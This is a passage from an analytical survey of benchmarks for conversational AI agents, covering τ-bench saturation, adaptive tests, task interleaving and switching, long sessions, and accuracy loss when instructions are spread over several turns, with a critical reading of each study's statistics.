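| GPT-4.1, tested by Barres and colleagues | June 2025 | 34% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tested by Barres and colleagues | June 2025 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2, tested by OpenAI | March 2026 | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4, tested by OpenAI | March 2026 | 98.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with the benchmark's original prompts | April 2026 | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.5 with the benchmark's original prompts | April 2026 | 98.0% |

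GPT-5.4 appears twice because OpenAI's April announcement gave it a second, lower score "with original prompts". The March figure probably used adjusted prompts, although the March announcement didn't say so. The difference of 6.1 points, or about seven tasks out of 114, is larger than GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.4 in the April comparison. OpenAI left other laboratories' results out of that comparison because they had used adjusted prompts. An interactive test fixes the tasks, but developers can still gain several points by changing what they tell the agent.

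These scores contradict the simplest argument for interactive tests, that agents do well alone and badly with a user. If GPT-5.5 solves 98% of the tasks while guiding a user, removing the user could add at most two points. The gap was 18 to 25 points in 2025, so it has nearly disappeared, at least on these tasks and with this simulator. The score is also higher than would be possible if 6% of conversations had fatal simulator errors. Either the 6% estimate was too high, which is quite possible because it came from 50 conversations, or stronger agents can guide the user past errors that looked fatal.

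The four premises still hold, because they concern what a test can observe and don't depend on agents failing. A score of 98% is good evidence, which a static test couldn't have provided, that the agent can get information from a cooperative user and finish the job. It is weaker evidence of reliability, since OpenAI's tables give only the single-attempt score. Pass^8 would be about 85% if the remaining failures were random, but about 98% if the same two or three tasks failed every time.

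Saturation does mean telecom can no longer rank the best models. One task is worth 0.9 points, so the difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in March was less than one task. The results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a later model, don't include any version of τ-bench.

Agents still fail many tasks in harder conversational tests. In Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, where the agent must also search a large collection of company documents, the best score in December 2026 was 51.3%. Voice agents also score lower than text agents. According to Sierra's *τ-voice*, the best voice agent solved 67% of tasks inherited from τ-bench, compared with about 85% for leading text agents. Some of the text agents' failures may have come from flawed tasks, which Sierra has since tried to correct.

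### Tests that choose the next question

In an adaptive test, an agent's results determine what it is asked next. In *LLM-AS-AN-INTERVIEWER* (2024), one language model interviews another. The interviewer first alters questions from an existing benchmark, so that memorised answers are less useful. It then gives feedback on the answers and asks follow-up questions. The process ends with a report on the interviewed model's strengths and weaknesses, with examples from the interview. Giving feedback can show whether a model improves after criticism, which a single answer can't. But models that give different first answers get different feedback, so some may get better hints.

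Komoravolu and Mrini's Agent-Testing Agent chooses whole conversations this way, making the next one harder or easier according to a judge's score. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DynSTEER*, observe that such systems adapt the choice of tests but not the scoring within each one. Their own system does the reverse. It keeps the task fixed, divides the agent's work into stages, and scores each stage on qualities such as progress, safety and efficiency. After each stage it changes the weight w of every quality in proportion to

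w × exp(α(1 − s) + βu),

where s is the agent's latest score on that quality, u is the judge's uncertainty, and α and β are constants that set how strongly the weights respond. Weak or uncertain qualities therefore count for more in the next stage, and a more thorough judge examines them. The system can also stop a run that looks beyond saving.

On ToolSandbox, a conversational test of tool use, this method widened the gap between the best and worst of four models from about 5 points to 8 and cut the agents' steps by 18%. The wider gap is hard to interpret, however, because the agents are no longer scored by the same rule. Suppose there are only two qualities, safety and efficiency, with equal weights at first and α = 1, and the judge is always certain. In the first stage, agent A scores 1 on safety and 0.2 on efficiency, while agent B scores 0.2 on safety and 1 on efficiency. In the second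 stage, both score 0.5 on safety and 0.9 on efficiency. Efficiency now has a weight of 0.69 for A and 0.31 for B, so A gets 0.78 and B gets 0.62 for identical work. The method may be a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it's a poor way to rank agents.

Agents that answer different questions can still be compared if the questions' difficulties are known on a common scale. Hofmann and colleagues' method does this for single questions. For example, two models might have abilities of 2 and 0, and every question a discrimination of 1. An adaptive test gives each model questions near its own level, so both get about half of them right, even though the weaker model would answer only about 12% of the stronger one's questions correctly. Their ability estimates still differ because they take account of difficulty.

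Those difficulties come from many earlier models' answers to the same questions. No earlier model has attempted a conversation that a program has just invented, so if the program rates its difficulty 8 out of 10, that rating is a guess. Any error in it carries over into the estimate of the agent's ability. A single rating also doesn't fit every agent, since a task that depends on a long policy may be hard for one and easy for another.

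For now, adaptive conversational tests are more useful for finding faults than for ranking agents. A developer who wants to do both could use an adaptive program to find tasks that each agent fails, then give all of those tasks to every agent. The collection should include the same number of tasks from each agent's failures, since tasks found by probing one agent tend to make that agent look worse than the others.

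## The case for several tasks in one conversation

Nearly every test described so far gives the agent one task per conversation, but people often switch between several. Someone may add eggs to a shopping list, ask for directions, and then say that the eggs are already in the fridge. An agent that handles each of these tasks well alone could still carry a detail from one into another, or lose track of one while working on the next. Separate tests would then overestimate how well it handles such conversations. Making the simulated user more realistic wouldn't fix this if that user still brought only one task.

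In 2024 Castillo-Bolado and colleagues reported that language models generally perform well on single tasks but struggle when the same tasks are interleaved. Their evidence is better than most because they ran the same tasks both ways, but it supports a weaker claim. With interleaving, two models' scores fell sharply, most of the others lost about a point out of ten, and two improved.

Their claim is about separate tasks that share a conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) spreads a single task over many turns, which is a different change with its own evidence.

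### How the LTM Benchmark mixes tasks

The LTM (long-term memory) benchmark has 11 scenarios. In three of them, the agent has to keep track of facts that change: the user's favourite colour, the user's name and a shopping list. In others, it has to give directions across an imaginary town, identify a joke from the time the user told it, decode three cryptic messages about a spy meeting, or work out where a character will look for an object that someone has moved. In two scenarios, the agent must remember an instruction, either to add a quote to a particular future reply or to answer a trigger phrase with a set sentence. In ChapterBreak, it has to choose which of six openings begins the next chapter of a story. In the last scenario, the agent plays a restaurant customer whose waiter brings the wrong dish.

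Each scenario appears three times, which makes 33 tests in one long conversation. Each test scores between 0 and 1. The benchmark averages the three scores for each scenario and adds up the averages, for a maximum of 11. Before a repetition, the user tells the agent to disregard the previous one.

The main setting is the memory span, the length of conversation over which each test spreads its messages. The researchers used spans of 2,000, 32,000, 120,000, 200,000 and 500,000 tokens. One name test, for example, has five statements and a question. The messages after the first are sent once 18%, 36%, 54%, 72% and 90% of the span has passed, which is about every 360 tokens in a 2,000-token span.

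A scheduler fills the gaps by the following rules:

1. It keeps sending messages from the current test until that test ends or pauses.
2. It then looks for a paused test whose wait is over, and resumes it.
3. If there is none, it starts a new test, provided that the new test's messages won't interfere with those already open.
4. If it can't do that either, it moves the clock forward or sends filler.

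The filler is a small task in which the user sends trivia questions with their answers and the agent has to copy out the answers as a list. In earlier trials, agents sometimes disengaged when the user simply talked at them. For plain language models, the system can save money by inserting the expected list into the conversation, so the history may include text the model did not produce.

Most of the scenarios follow a script. The restaurant is the main exception, since the waiter's next line depends on what the agent ordered. The user opens the conversation by announcing a long-term memory benchmark and asking for extremely brief answers. This warning gives the agent a reason to retain details it might otherwise drop, so its scores may be too high. On the other hand, few real users would switch from a spy's riddle to a shopping list every few hundred words.

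### A short example

The following sequence is invented but follows the benchmark's rules for three of the scenarios. The delayed instruction arrives in message 4, and the reply to that message counts as the first, so the quote is due in the reply to message 7.

| Message | Task | What the user says | How the agent can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shopping | Add three eggs to the list | |
| 2 | Names | The user is called Jane | |
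| 3 | Quote | A line from Aristotle | |
| 4 | Quote | Add that line to the fourth reply, counting this one | Adding it immediately |
| 5 | Shopping | One egg is no longer needed | Removing all the eggs |
| 6 | Names | The user is now called Liam | Discarding "Jane" as out of date |
| 7 | Names | List every name so far | Listing only Liam, or forgetting the quote |
| 8 | Shopping | Say what is on the list | Answering three eggs instead of two |

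Message 7 is the hardest because two tasks are due at once and the user mentions only one of them. Miscounting by one reply was the most common failure in the quote scenario. The names task is difficult in a different way because it needs the whole history, while the shopping task needs only the latest state.

Agents also confuse a test with earlier repetitions of it. Suppose a previous names test used "Tom", and the agent now answers Jane, Liam and Tom. The benchmark divides the number of correct names by the number expected or the number given, whichever is larger, so the agent gets 2/3. Many agents made this mistake despite being told to disregard the earlier test. In one of the longer runs, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered the spy question by listing five meetings with five people. Each spy test has three contacts and one meeting, so the model had evidently mixed two tests. It ended the same reply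 with a line from Nelson Mandela, which belonged to the quote task.

### Scores alone and interleaved

The best comparison is between the isolated run and the 2,000-token run, which interleaved the tests over a short distance. Both used the same stored test definitions, but the 2,000-token run has a maximum score of 10 because the researchers dropped ChapterBreak, which is too long for that span. To make the totals comparable, the table subtracts each model's ChapterBreak score from its isolated total. Where that score is uncertain, the table allows for any value from 0 to 1.

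| Model | Isolated, out of 11 | Isolated without ChapterBreak, out of 10 | Interleaved at 2,000 tokens, out of 10 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 8.3 | 8.3 | 7.8 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.2 | 7.2 to 8.2 | 1.9 | −6.3 to −5.3 |
| GPT-4 turbo | 7.9 | 7.9 | 6.6 | −1.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.8 | about 6.8 | 5.6 | about −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 7.6 | 7.3 | 5.9 | −1.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.4 | 6.4 to 7.4 | 6.5 | −0.9 to +0.1 |
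| Mixtral 8x7B | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.4 | −3.6 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.6 | +0.7 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 4.1 | 3.1 to 4.1 | 4.7 | +0.6 to +1.6 |

"Struggle" fairly describes Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, but not Claude 3 Opus. It is plainly wrong for GPT-3.5 turbo and Mixtral 8x22B, although their scores had little room to fall because they did badly on the isolated tasks.

Llama's collapse probably has little to do with switching between tasks. Of its three repetitions at 2,000 tokens, the first scored 5.2 out of 10 and the second and third scored 0.2 each. This is roughly what one would expect if the conversation outgrew Llama's context window of only 8,000 tokens partway through. That doesn't fully explain the collapse, because the messages each test needed should still have been within the last 2,000 tokens or so. The way the software handled the overflow may have contributed.

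A second version of Llama supports this reading. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues gave the same model, with the same small window, a memory system that stores the conversation, retrieves the relevant pieces for each message and keeps a running notepad. It scored 6.9 on the interleaved tasks. One of those points comes from the jokes scenario, which plain models can't reliably solve because they aren't told the time, whereas the memory system records when each message arrived. Without that scenario, the score is 5.9 out of 9, against 1.9 for plain Llama. So the model could do most of these tasks while they were interleaved, as long as another system chose which text it saw. With the memory system, interleaving lowered Llama's score by a little over one point, about as much as it lowered the GPT-4 models' scores.

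### What lies behind a one-point drop

The pattern is less clear in the individual scenarios than in the totals. Claude 3 Opus lost half a point, all of it in the restaurant scenario. It scored full marks there in isolation, but it didn't get past the first stage in two of the three interleaved repetitions. Its averages in the other nine scenarios were the same in both runs.

GPT-4 turbo's 1.3-point drop combines a large gain with larger losses. It failed all three quote tests in isolation but passed all three when they were interleaved, while its three spy meeting scores fell from full marks to zero. It also did worse on the directions, moved object and restaurant tasks, scoring 0.6 on the restaurant task every time. A 0.6 means passing three of the five stages, and the fourth is noticing that the waiter has brought the wrong dish. GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern. Interleaving may therefore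 make agents less alert to something unexpected, rather than making every task harder, but three repetitions are far too few to establish this.

They are also too few for most of the totals. The published spreads describe how much a total would vary if one picked a single repetition from each scenario. Averaging three repetitions, with more ruled out by cost, cuts that variation to about 0.7 of its size. GPT-4o's drop of 1.4 points therefore has a standard error of roughly 0.8, so it is less than two standard errors, and Claude's half-point drop is well within the noise. Three OpenAI models dropped by similar amounts, which is some reassurance, but they all faced the same few tests.

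The grading also had errors. GPT-4 turbo graded parts of the restaurant scenario and sometimes mistook a question about a dish for an order. This could end the test early, and the researchers then had to estimate the agent's credit from its other attempts. In the jokes scenario, the grader sometimes accepted the wrong joke. Grading in the spy scenario relied on particular words and could reject a correct interpretation that used others. The scenario's final question also referred to "a meeting", which led some agents to assume that there were several. The researchers corrected by hand the errors they found and kept the original grades so that others can check their decisions. But all of Claude's loss came from one of the scenarios that needed the most correction.

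The longer conversations don't support the general claim either. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in a million tokens, scored 7.4 out of 11 when the tests were given in isolation and 7.7 when the same kinds of test were spread over 200,000 tokens. GPT-4o fell from 5.9 at 120,000 tokens to 0.9 at 500,000, but its context window held only 128,000 tokens, so much of the text it needed no longer fit.

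The LTM Benchmark shows that a model's performance on isolated tasks doesn't predict its performance in a mixed conversation. Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Opus were almost level on the isolated tasks but about six points apart on the interleaved ones. Even if Llama's small context window caused the gap, it would have mattered to a developer choosing between the two models for a long-running assistant.

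### Switching task once

A simpler experiment changes the task only once. Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Task Interference*, filled a conversation with examples of one task and then asked a question from another. The five datasets covered news summaries, questions about tweets, film-review sentiment, and multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra and on human ageing. These gave 15 task switches. The earlier replies were always the correct reference answers, so the history never contained the model's own mistakes. The control was the same question with no history.

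The next table gives the results when the final question was about algebra and followed six earlier turns. The percentages are relative to the model's accuracy without the earlier turns, so a 10% fall from 40% correct means 36% correct.

| Earlier task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | −10.4 ± 11.3 | −7.6 ± 4.5 | −19.3 ± 1.2 | −22.6 ± 7.3 |
| Questions about tweets | −14.1 ± 11.9 | −7.6 ± 2.7 | −12.3 ± 4.4 | −8.5 ± 6.0 |
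| Film-review sentiment | +1.8 ± 3.8 | −9.2 ± 3.1 | −13.1 ± 4.6 | +12.2 ± 5.6 |
| Algebra, so no switch | +16.2 ± 5.5 | +0.3 ± 3.1 | −1.4 ± 14.9 | +32.9 ± 12.1 |

Ten of the twelve switches reduced accuracy, though GPT-3.5's loss after news summaries is within its margin of error. The clearest exception is Mistral, which did 12% better at algebra after a task about films. When the final question was about film reviews, a much easier task, the changes ranged from only −5.3% to +2.7%, and five of the twelve were improvements.

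Gupta and colleagues also wanted a measure that works without knowing the right answer. Let u be the new question, h the history, and r* the reply that the model would give with no history. They define the model's sensitivity to a switch as

τ = E[log(P(r* | u) / P(r* | u, h))],

the average, over questions and histories, of how much less likely the history makes that original reply. If τ is zero, the history has made no difference on average. For Llama 2, switching from film reviews to algebra gave a τ of 9.9, which means that the history typically made the original reply about 20,000 times less likely.

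τ measures change, whether or not that change is harmful. Llama's highest value, 31.5, came from algebra questions that followed other algebra questions, where its accuracy barely moved. A high τ could be a useful warning that the history is influencing the model, but someone would still have to check whether the answers had got worse. The researchers also tried to predict which task switches harm performance. The length of the earlier replies didn't help, and a ranking of how different the tasks were helped only a little.

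Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026), in *Multimodal Task Interference*, repeated the exercise with images and found far larger effects. GPT-4.1-mini scored 35% worse on image tasks after five text-only examples, but only 4.5% worse on text-only tasks after image examples. However, they used a different baseline, comparing a history from another task with a history from the same task, never with no history. They did this so that both conditions would include earlier text, which separates the effect of switching tasks from the effect of having a history at all.

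But examples of the same task usually help, so losing that help looks like interference. In the table above, earlier algebra questions raised Mistral's accuracy by 33%. A history from another task that had no effect would count as a 25% loss by this method, because 1/1.33 is about 0.75. Scoring on some of the image tasks also favors short answers in a particular form, which a model can pick up from examples. The direction of the asymmetry is probably real, but the size of the drop doesn't measure how much worse a model would do than in a new chat.

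### Tests that combine more tasks

All the models in the two 2024 studies are now obsolete. *T1-BENCH* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), from the American bank Capital One, is the largest recent test of combined tasks. It has 525 task templates for services such as flights, hotels, restaurants and kayak rental. Just over half involve one service, and the others combine two, three, four, eight or all eleven. The agent has up to 76 tools, and one of Google's Gemma 4 models simulates the user making the requests.

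Each agent attempted every task three times. A conversation passes only if the agent makes every tool call in the reference solution, with the right details, and gets identical results.

| Agent | Passed at least once in three attempts | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 61.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.7% | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.4, at low reasoning effort | 37.0% | 21.0% |

Surprisingly, a small open model beat two much larger commercial ones. GPT-5.4's reasoning setting probably hurt its performance, and Gemma may have benefited from talking to a closely related model. The scoring may also be too strict. An LLM judge gave Claude Opus 4.6 an average of 4.98 out of 5 for helpfulness, yet the model failed roughly half of the tasks even after three attempts. Either the judge's scores are too high or some of the conversations marked as failures served the user well.

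Pass rates fall as the number of services rises, steeply from four onwards, and no agent passed a task with eight or eleven services. Winata and colleagues attribute this to the added complexity of working across services. But a score that requires everything to be right falls as tasks accumulate, even if the tasks don't interfere with each other. An agent that handles each of three independent tasks 80% of the time will get all three right only 51% of the time.

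The zeros are especially weak evidence because both the eight-service and the eleven-service tasks include the restaurant service. That service has 15 tools, and the agents passed only 2.3% of their attempts when it was the only one involved. The twelve agents attempted each of the five eight-service templates three times, for a total of 180 conversations. Even if they had handled the other seven services perfectly, they would have passed only about four on average. With realistic success rates for the other services, zero is the most likely result.

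T1-Bench is a hard test of arranging complicated travel, but it can't measure how much of the difficulty comes from combining several services in one task. A proper control would split each combined task into its parts and run each part alone, with the same tools available. T1-Bench's single-service tasks come from different templates, have fewer tools and don't follow the same conversations. Its two largest kinds of task are also deliberately more abstract. The services in a combined task usually belong to the same trip, so the parts aren't really unrelated.

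Voice agents face a more literal kind of multitasking, because a user can interrupt one job to ask about another. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) tests agents that can listen and speak at the same time. When a user interrupted its report of a result, GPT Live 1.0 later finished the report 90% of the time, while the other four agents did so at most 60% of the time. GPT Live left out 3.5% of the information it should have given the user, and the others left out at least 23%. All five took longer to start work and to announce results when a task needed several tools rather than one, but these were different tasks, so the delay may partly reflect harder requests. The unfinished reports are better evidence for testing several tasks in one conversation, because an agent can only fail to resume a report after an interruption.

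Delayed instructions also have their own benchmark. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts a psychological test called Virtual Week, in which a person has to carry out intentions at the right moment while busy with something else. The agent works through a text schedule of seven simulated days, and *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) puts the number of decision steps at 80. The agent has to act when the time or event arrives, and not before. This is harder to fake than recall, because the agent gets no question to prompt it when something is due. The quote scenario in the LTM Benchmark had the same advantage, but it also required counting replies, which language models did badly, possibly for reasons unrelated to memory.

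### The same tasks, alone and in sequence

The best recent evidence comes from *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study that gave an agent tasks one after another rather than interleaving them. It took tasks from two existing benchmarks and ran each one both in a fresh session and as part of a long one. The long sessions had up to 20 tasks from GAIA2, which consists of errands on a simulated smartphone, or up to 40 from SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of real software problems. The tasks and the marking stayed the same, but in the long sessions the conversation and the agent's own files carried over from one task to the next.

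The researchers ordered the GAIA2 tasks so that completing one correctly would never make a later one impossible. For SWE-Bench Pro, they restored the right version of the code before every task so that a bad repair couldn't affect the next problem. If a task goes worse in the long session, the cause must therefore be either chance or something the agent has carried over, including any damage it did to the phone's data.

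In the long sessions, Claude Opus 4.6 stayed on average within 1.7 percentage points of its scores in separate sessions, and GPT-5.4 within 0.3. DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points, and its losses were similar across all three sets of tasks. The three models were within a few points of each other on the software problems in separate sessions, so the long sessions revealed a difference that the ordinary benchmark did not. The same was true of Llama and Claude in 2024, but the gap is much smaller now.

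Models became less reliable even when their average success rates were stable. The share of tasks that a model solved on every attempt fell in eight of nine comparisons. For GPT-5.4 on the software problems, it fell by 7.6 points, while the average success rate fell by only 0.2 points. This can happen when a model starts to fail occasionally on tasks it used to solve every time, and to succeed occasionally on tasks it used to fail. Each long session builds up a different history, so an agent meets the same task in different circumstances each time.

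The agents also wrote 20% to 60% less text per task, and on the software problems they inspected about a quarter to a third fewer files, having seen some of them already. This was often sensible, but in one session an agent wrote a small program that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, then reused it in later tasks without checking whether the address book was longer. Runs that relied on programs with such a fixed limit succeeded 77% of the time, against 87% for runs whose programs checked that they had retrieved everything. The agents chose which kind to write, so the limit may not explain the whole difference. Separate tests could hardly reveal this failure, because the shortcut may work on the task for which the agent wrote it.

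Training seems to affect this ability separately from skill at single tasks, which is a reason to measure it separately. Froger and colleagues trained one version of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer-30B, on separate phone errands and another on sequences of errands. On the software problems, which neither version had seen in this training, the first version's success rate was 21.9 points lower in long sessions than in fresh ones. The second version's was 6.0 points lower.

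*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) provides a second matched comparison, this time of agents working with and without interruptions. It gave nine agents the same 200 tasks in both conditions. In each task, the main agent delegates parts of the work to copies of itself, whose results arrived either one at a time while it was working or together at the end. Interruptions lowered the success rate modestly, from 29.7% to 26.0%, and all nine agents did worse with them. The agents had particular trouble with duplicate reports, which required no action. Telling three of the agents to remake their plans after every message improved their handling of the results only slightly. These interruptions come from other programs and concern the same overall job, so the result may not apply to a user with two unrelated requests.

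| Test | How the tasks meet | Does it run the same tasks alone? |
|---|---|---|
| LTM Benchmark, Castillo-Bolado and colleagues | Interleaved | Yes |
| Task switches, Gupta and colleagues | One switch after a series of another task | Yes, with no history |
| Image and text switches, Kawarada and colleagues | One switch | No, it compares them with a same-task history |
| T1-Bench, Winata and colleagues | Two to eleven services in one conversation | No |
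| *Joi-Bench-Task* | Spoken requests that overlap | No, the single-tool tasks are different |
| Long sessions, Froger and colleagues | One after another, up to 40 | Yes |
| *Async-RBench* | Results interrupt work on one larger task | It runs the same tasks without interruptions |

None of the 2026 tests in the table both interleaves a user's unrelated requests and runs each request on its own. The long sessions come closest, and they suggest that the average loss for a leading model would be small. But the agents in those sessions always finished one task before starting the next, whereas the 2024 claim was about situations where an agent has to keep track of an unfinished task, such as a booking, while doing another, such as changing someone's address.

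This gap wouldn't be hard to fill. A designer could take pairs of existing tasks and run them with the same tools in four ways: alone, alone with irrelevant text as long as the other task, one after the other, and interleaved. Comparing the first two conditions would show how much performance drops in a longer conversation, and comparing the last two would show how much it drops when the agent has to switch between tasks. The telecom tasks from τ²-Bench would suit this well. They no longer separate the best agents, but if an agent solves 98% of them alone, there is room to measure even a large drop in its score.

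## Whether the same task gets harder when spread over several turns

A conversation can be difficult even when it contains only one task, because users often give the details a few at a time. Agents usually score lower on conversational tests than on single questions, but that may be because the conversational tests contain harder tasks. To isolate the effect of conversation, researchers have to give the same agent the same task both in a single message and over several turns.

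Many comparisons don't keep the task the same. Xu and colleagues note that leading models score close to the maximum on IFEval, a test of instructions given in single messages, and conclude that this ability "does not carry over" to ComplexIF, their own multi-turn test. But the two tests contain different tasks, and the number of turns made no detectable difference within ComplexIF, so the gap may have little to do with conversation. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) has a similar problem. It uses real patients' questions to doctors, and GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on a follow-up. The follow-ups were different questions and may have been harder.

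### One instruction given in three ways

Laban and Hayashi's study of multi-turn conversation is the best-known matched comparison. They took instructions from existing single-message benchmarks and split each one into pieces, which they call shards. Laban and Hayashi illustrate this with a school arithmetic problem. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to reach 60. Eight melt every hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. The split version has five pieces:

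1. The user asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight.
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60 in total.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

An agent that answers after the fourth piece will probably say three hours, and it then has to change its answer when it learns about the melting.

A language model proposed the splits, and the researchers checked and edited them by hand. The first piece always gives the general goal, the others can come in any order, and together they contain everything in the original. The main experiment used three conditions:

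- **Full:** the agent gets the original instruction in one message.
- **Concatenated:** the agent gets all the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list.
- **Turn by turn:** the agent gets at most one piece per message.

In the turn-by-turn condition, GPT-4o-mini simulates the user. It has all the pieces, picks the one that best fits the conversation and rewords it slightly. For example, if the agent asks whether any snowballs melt, the simulated user can reveal the fifth piece. The agent gets any background it needs, such as a list of tools, but isn't told that more details will follow.

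After each reply, a program checks whether the agent has attempted an answer and, if so, scores it. The conversation ends when the agent answers correctly or the user runs out of pieces. The agent is scored on its best attempt, so it may get five tries at the snowball problem turn by turn but only one when given the whole problem in a single message. This favours the turn-by-turn condition, so a drop in score there is more convincing.

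The concatenated condition checks whether the task was split correctly. If the rewording had lost a fact, such as the rate of melting, agents would fail the concatenated version too. An agent that solves both single-message versions but fails turn by turn must be struggling with how the information arrives. This control doesn't cover the simulated user's small rewordings, but Laban and Hayashi reviewed several hundred conversations and found errors that hurt the agent in fewer than 2% of them. The control also can't separate the effect of the missing details from the effect of the agent's own earlier replies.

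### An average drop of 39%

The experiment covered 15 models, from small open ones to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and six tasks with 90 to 120 instructions each. Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each condition, except that Phi-4 and OLMo-2-13B skipped the summary task, which was too long for their context windows. This produced more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Four tasks have right or wrong answers. The other two, writing a caption for a table and summarising a set of documents with citations, are scored from 0 to 100. The table gives the average across models, calculated from the published scores.

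| Task | Full | Concatenated | Turn by turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72.1 | 65.6 | 50.6 |
| Database queries | 87.6 | 80.9 | 35.6 |
| Calls to software tools | 90.0 | 89.5 | 50.8 |
| School arithmetic | 87.1 | 86.2 | 60.4 |
| Table captions | 35.5 | 35.9 | 24.2 |
| Summaries (13 models) | 21.9 | 21.0 | 14.0 |
| Average of the six tasks | 65.7 | 63.2 | 39.3 |

Turn-by-turn scores were on average 39% lower than full scores. Scores fell in 87 of the 88 combinations of model and task. The exception was Cohere's Command A, which gained 0.2 points on captions. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others. Very long text can't explain the drop, because every task needed fewer than 20,000 tokens and most needed fewer than 8,000.

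Concatenated scores averaged 95.1% of full scores, so lost information explains little of the overall drop. It may explain more in particular cases, such as Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 72.0 on the full Python tasks, 52.7 on the concatenated ones and 51.6 turn by turn. Nearly all of its drop occurred without a multi-turn conversation.

The 39% figure is the average of the 15 models' relative drops, and it is the figure that matches the published scores. It can be confusing because the introduction, in both the May 2025 preprint and the ICLR 2026 version, describes a fall from 90% to 65%, a relative drop of only 28%. Those scores can't be averages over all the results, which are about 66 and 39, although both pairs are roughly 25 points apart. The preprint's opening figure also gives 35% where its abstract gives 39%.

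### Good runs and bad runs

A lower average could mean that an agent always does somewhat worse, or that it sometimes does well and sometimes fails badly. To tell these apart, Laban and Hayashi took the ten scores S that a model got on one instruction and defined

aptitude = P90(S)

unreliability = P90(S) − P10(S),

where P90 and P10 are the 90th and 10th percentiles. With ten scores in ascending order, the usual method puts the 90th percentile a tenth of the way from the ninth score to the tenth. It puts the 10th percentile nine-tenths of the way from the first score to the second. Here are two invented sets of scores for the same caption task.

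| Condition | Ten scores | Mean | P10 | Aptitude (P90) | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 60, 70, 72, 74, 75, 76, 78, 80, 82, 92 | 75.9 | 69 | 83 | 14 |
| Turn by turn | 10, 20, 35, 50, 60, 65, 70, 75, 80, 90 | 55.5 | 19 | 81 | 62 |

In the second row, the 90th percentile is 80 + 0.1 × (90 − 80) = 81, and the 10th is 10 + 0.9 × (20 − 10) = 19. The mean is 20 points lower than in the first row, although the agent's best runs are almost as good.

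The real results were similar. Averaged over the 15 models, spreading tasks over several turns lowered aptitude from about 76 to 65 (15%) and raised unreliability from about 24 to 50 (112%). In the concatenated condition, aptitude was about 75 and unreliability about 26, close to the full condition. Laban and Hayashi conclude that spreading a task over several turns mainly makes agents less reliable and only slightly reduces their aptitude.

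That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because both measures are crude for tasks with right or wrong answers. Suppose an agent solves a problem in all ten runs when it gets the full instruction, but in only two of ten when it gets the instruction turn by turn. Its aptitude is still 100, and the whole loss counts as unreliability. Taking the best attempt in each conversation also helps keep aptitude high. The results do show that agents could still solve many of the problems in at least some runs, but a small loss of aptitude can hide a very large fall in the success rate.

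A smaller experiment used 31 instructions, each split into anywhere from one to eight pieces. Laban and Hayashi found that two pieces were enough to cause trouble and concluded that finer splits made little further difference. That conclusion fits GPT-4o-mini, whose unreliability rose from 32 with one piece to 45 with two and 56 with eight. It fits GPT-4o less well, since its unreliability rose from 19 to 49 to 71. With so few instructions, the difference between the two models may be chance.

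### Reruns with newer models

All 15 models are now old. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team repeated the test on newer models. The drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on the Python tasks. However, the article compares the turn-by-turn and concatenated conditions. Measured that way, the original drop would have been about 36%, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

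Two other groups reran the tasks later in 2026. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used all six tasks and scored only the agent's last reply. The newest models lost less but still lost a good deal. Working turn by turn lowered scores by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 19.3 for the much older GPT-4o. Of the five models tested, Grok had the highest score when given the full task at once, but not the smallest loss.

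Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, used 414 instructions from the four tasks with right or wrong answers. They also scored only the final reply. Across eight models, the average score fell from 91.7% with the original instruction to 55.4% when the instruction was given over several turns, a relative drop of 40%. The table gives the scores of three recent models.

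| Task | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96% → 93% | 97% → 88% | 98% → 95% |
| School arithmetic | 95% → 77% | 95% → 65% | 98% → 56% |
| Database queries | 94% → 43% | 94% → 42% | 93% → 36% |
| Calls to software tools | 87% → 41% | 95% → 51% | 94% → 38% |

Two of these models lost only three points on Python but more than half of their score on database queries, a difference that a single average would hide. Chen and colleagues suggest that progress in coding assistants may explain the Python results.

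The database test itself may be limiting the scores, though. Five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43% turn by turn, even though they differ widely in ability and one is a fairly small open model. For example, an agent might write a correct query but leave it out of its reply to a minor last detail, which would count as a failure when only the last reply is scored. The comparison also lacks a concatenated condition, which could have ruled out some faults in the wording.

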